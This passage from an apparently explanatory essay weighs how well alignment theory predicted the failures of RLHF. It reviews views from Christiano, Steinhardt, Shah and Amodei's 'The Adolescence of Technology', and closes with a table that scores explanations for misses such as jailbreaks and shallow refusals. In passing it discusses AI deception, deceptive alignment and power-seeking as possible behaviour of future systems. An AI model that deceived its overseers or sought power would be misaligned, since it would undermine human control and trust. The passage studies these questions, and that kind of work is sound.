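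Much of that exchange was about false alarms, a different kind of error from missed failures. A critic cited a 2019 post, co-written by Shah, that treated it as hard to get a household robot to tidy up without breaking things its owners had forgotten to mention. The critic argued that by 2023 GPT-4 mostly did what people meant, and that the field should have admitted this had been easier than expected. People from MIRI answered that they had always worried about an AI that understands its makers but has other goals. The critic replied that GPT-4 both understood instructions and acted on them. Shah warned against reading too much into papers and posts for machine learning audiences, where authors often could not give their real motives because reviewers would object to any mention of artificial general intelligence.

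Christiano thought his expectations had been somewhat more accurate than those of other alignment researchers. He had expected AI systems to become good at predicting what people would rate highly long before they were dangerous. He worried mainly about deception and about proposals too clever for people to evaluate. In his retrospective, he argued that researchers can make reasonable arguments about how RLHF will eventually fail, but learn more by building it. He also thought that a lot of older alignment work addressed problems that RLHF solves and missed the important ways RLHF fails.

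Steinhardt's view was less one-sided. He wrote in *More Is Different for AI* that philosophical approaches give significantly too little weight to data, that most machine learning researchers significantly underrate philosophy, and that no single approach is good enough. *Anchor Weights for ML* gives current machine learning a weight of 4, the study of complex systems 3, and thought experiments 2, which is about a fifth of the total. Comparisons such as evolution and the economy get smaller weights. A commenter objected that all of Steinhardt's examples of surprising change came from engineering, and that he gave no case in which philosophy had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming it had.

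The argument resumed in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, who was lead author on *Concrete Problems* and now heads Anthropic, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Amodei wrote that predictions of inevitable disaster rest on a hidden assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In a passage that a commenter quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that models instead inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations. Some readers accused him of attacking a straw man, which the commenter disputes. Others replied that power helps with almost any large goal, so a system that doesn't tend to seek power would be less capable than one that does, whatever the personality of today's models.

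The five failures give Amodei's view some support, because none of them requires a model to have a goal of its own, but they are weak evidence about future agents. They also don't show that people who build models forecast better. *Concrete Problems* missed them too, and Amodei and most of his co-authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI.

How much each miss should lower trust in alignment theory depends on why it happened. Lost variety and less accurate confidence follow from mathematics that theorists already used, so those misses reflect questions people didn't ask rather than faulty methods. Silence from theorists is therefore poor evidence that a training method is safe. Shallow refusals are more damaging to the theory because its usual reasoning gives the wrong answer about them. Forecasts that rest only on what would score highest deserve less confidence for that reason, whether they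 are alarming or reassuring. Steinhardt took little comfort from the same point about deceptive alignment, since training that depends on an unknown bias might also produce something nobody has thought of.

Each entry in the grid is a judgement of how far one explanation accounts for one miss. The field's interest in catastrophe is the broadest explanation, but also the hardest to test, because almost any omission can be attributed to a lack of interest.

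| What theorists did | Less variety | Less accurate confidence | Longer answers | Shallow refusals | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured an agent with a goal | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Treated raters as accurate or randomly noisy | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoned from the best possible score | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Saw the AI as the adversary | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
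| Looked for catastrophic failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
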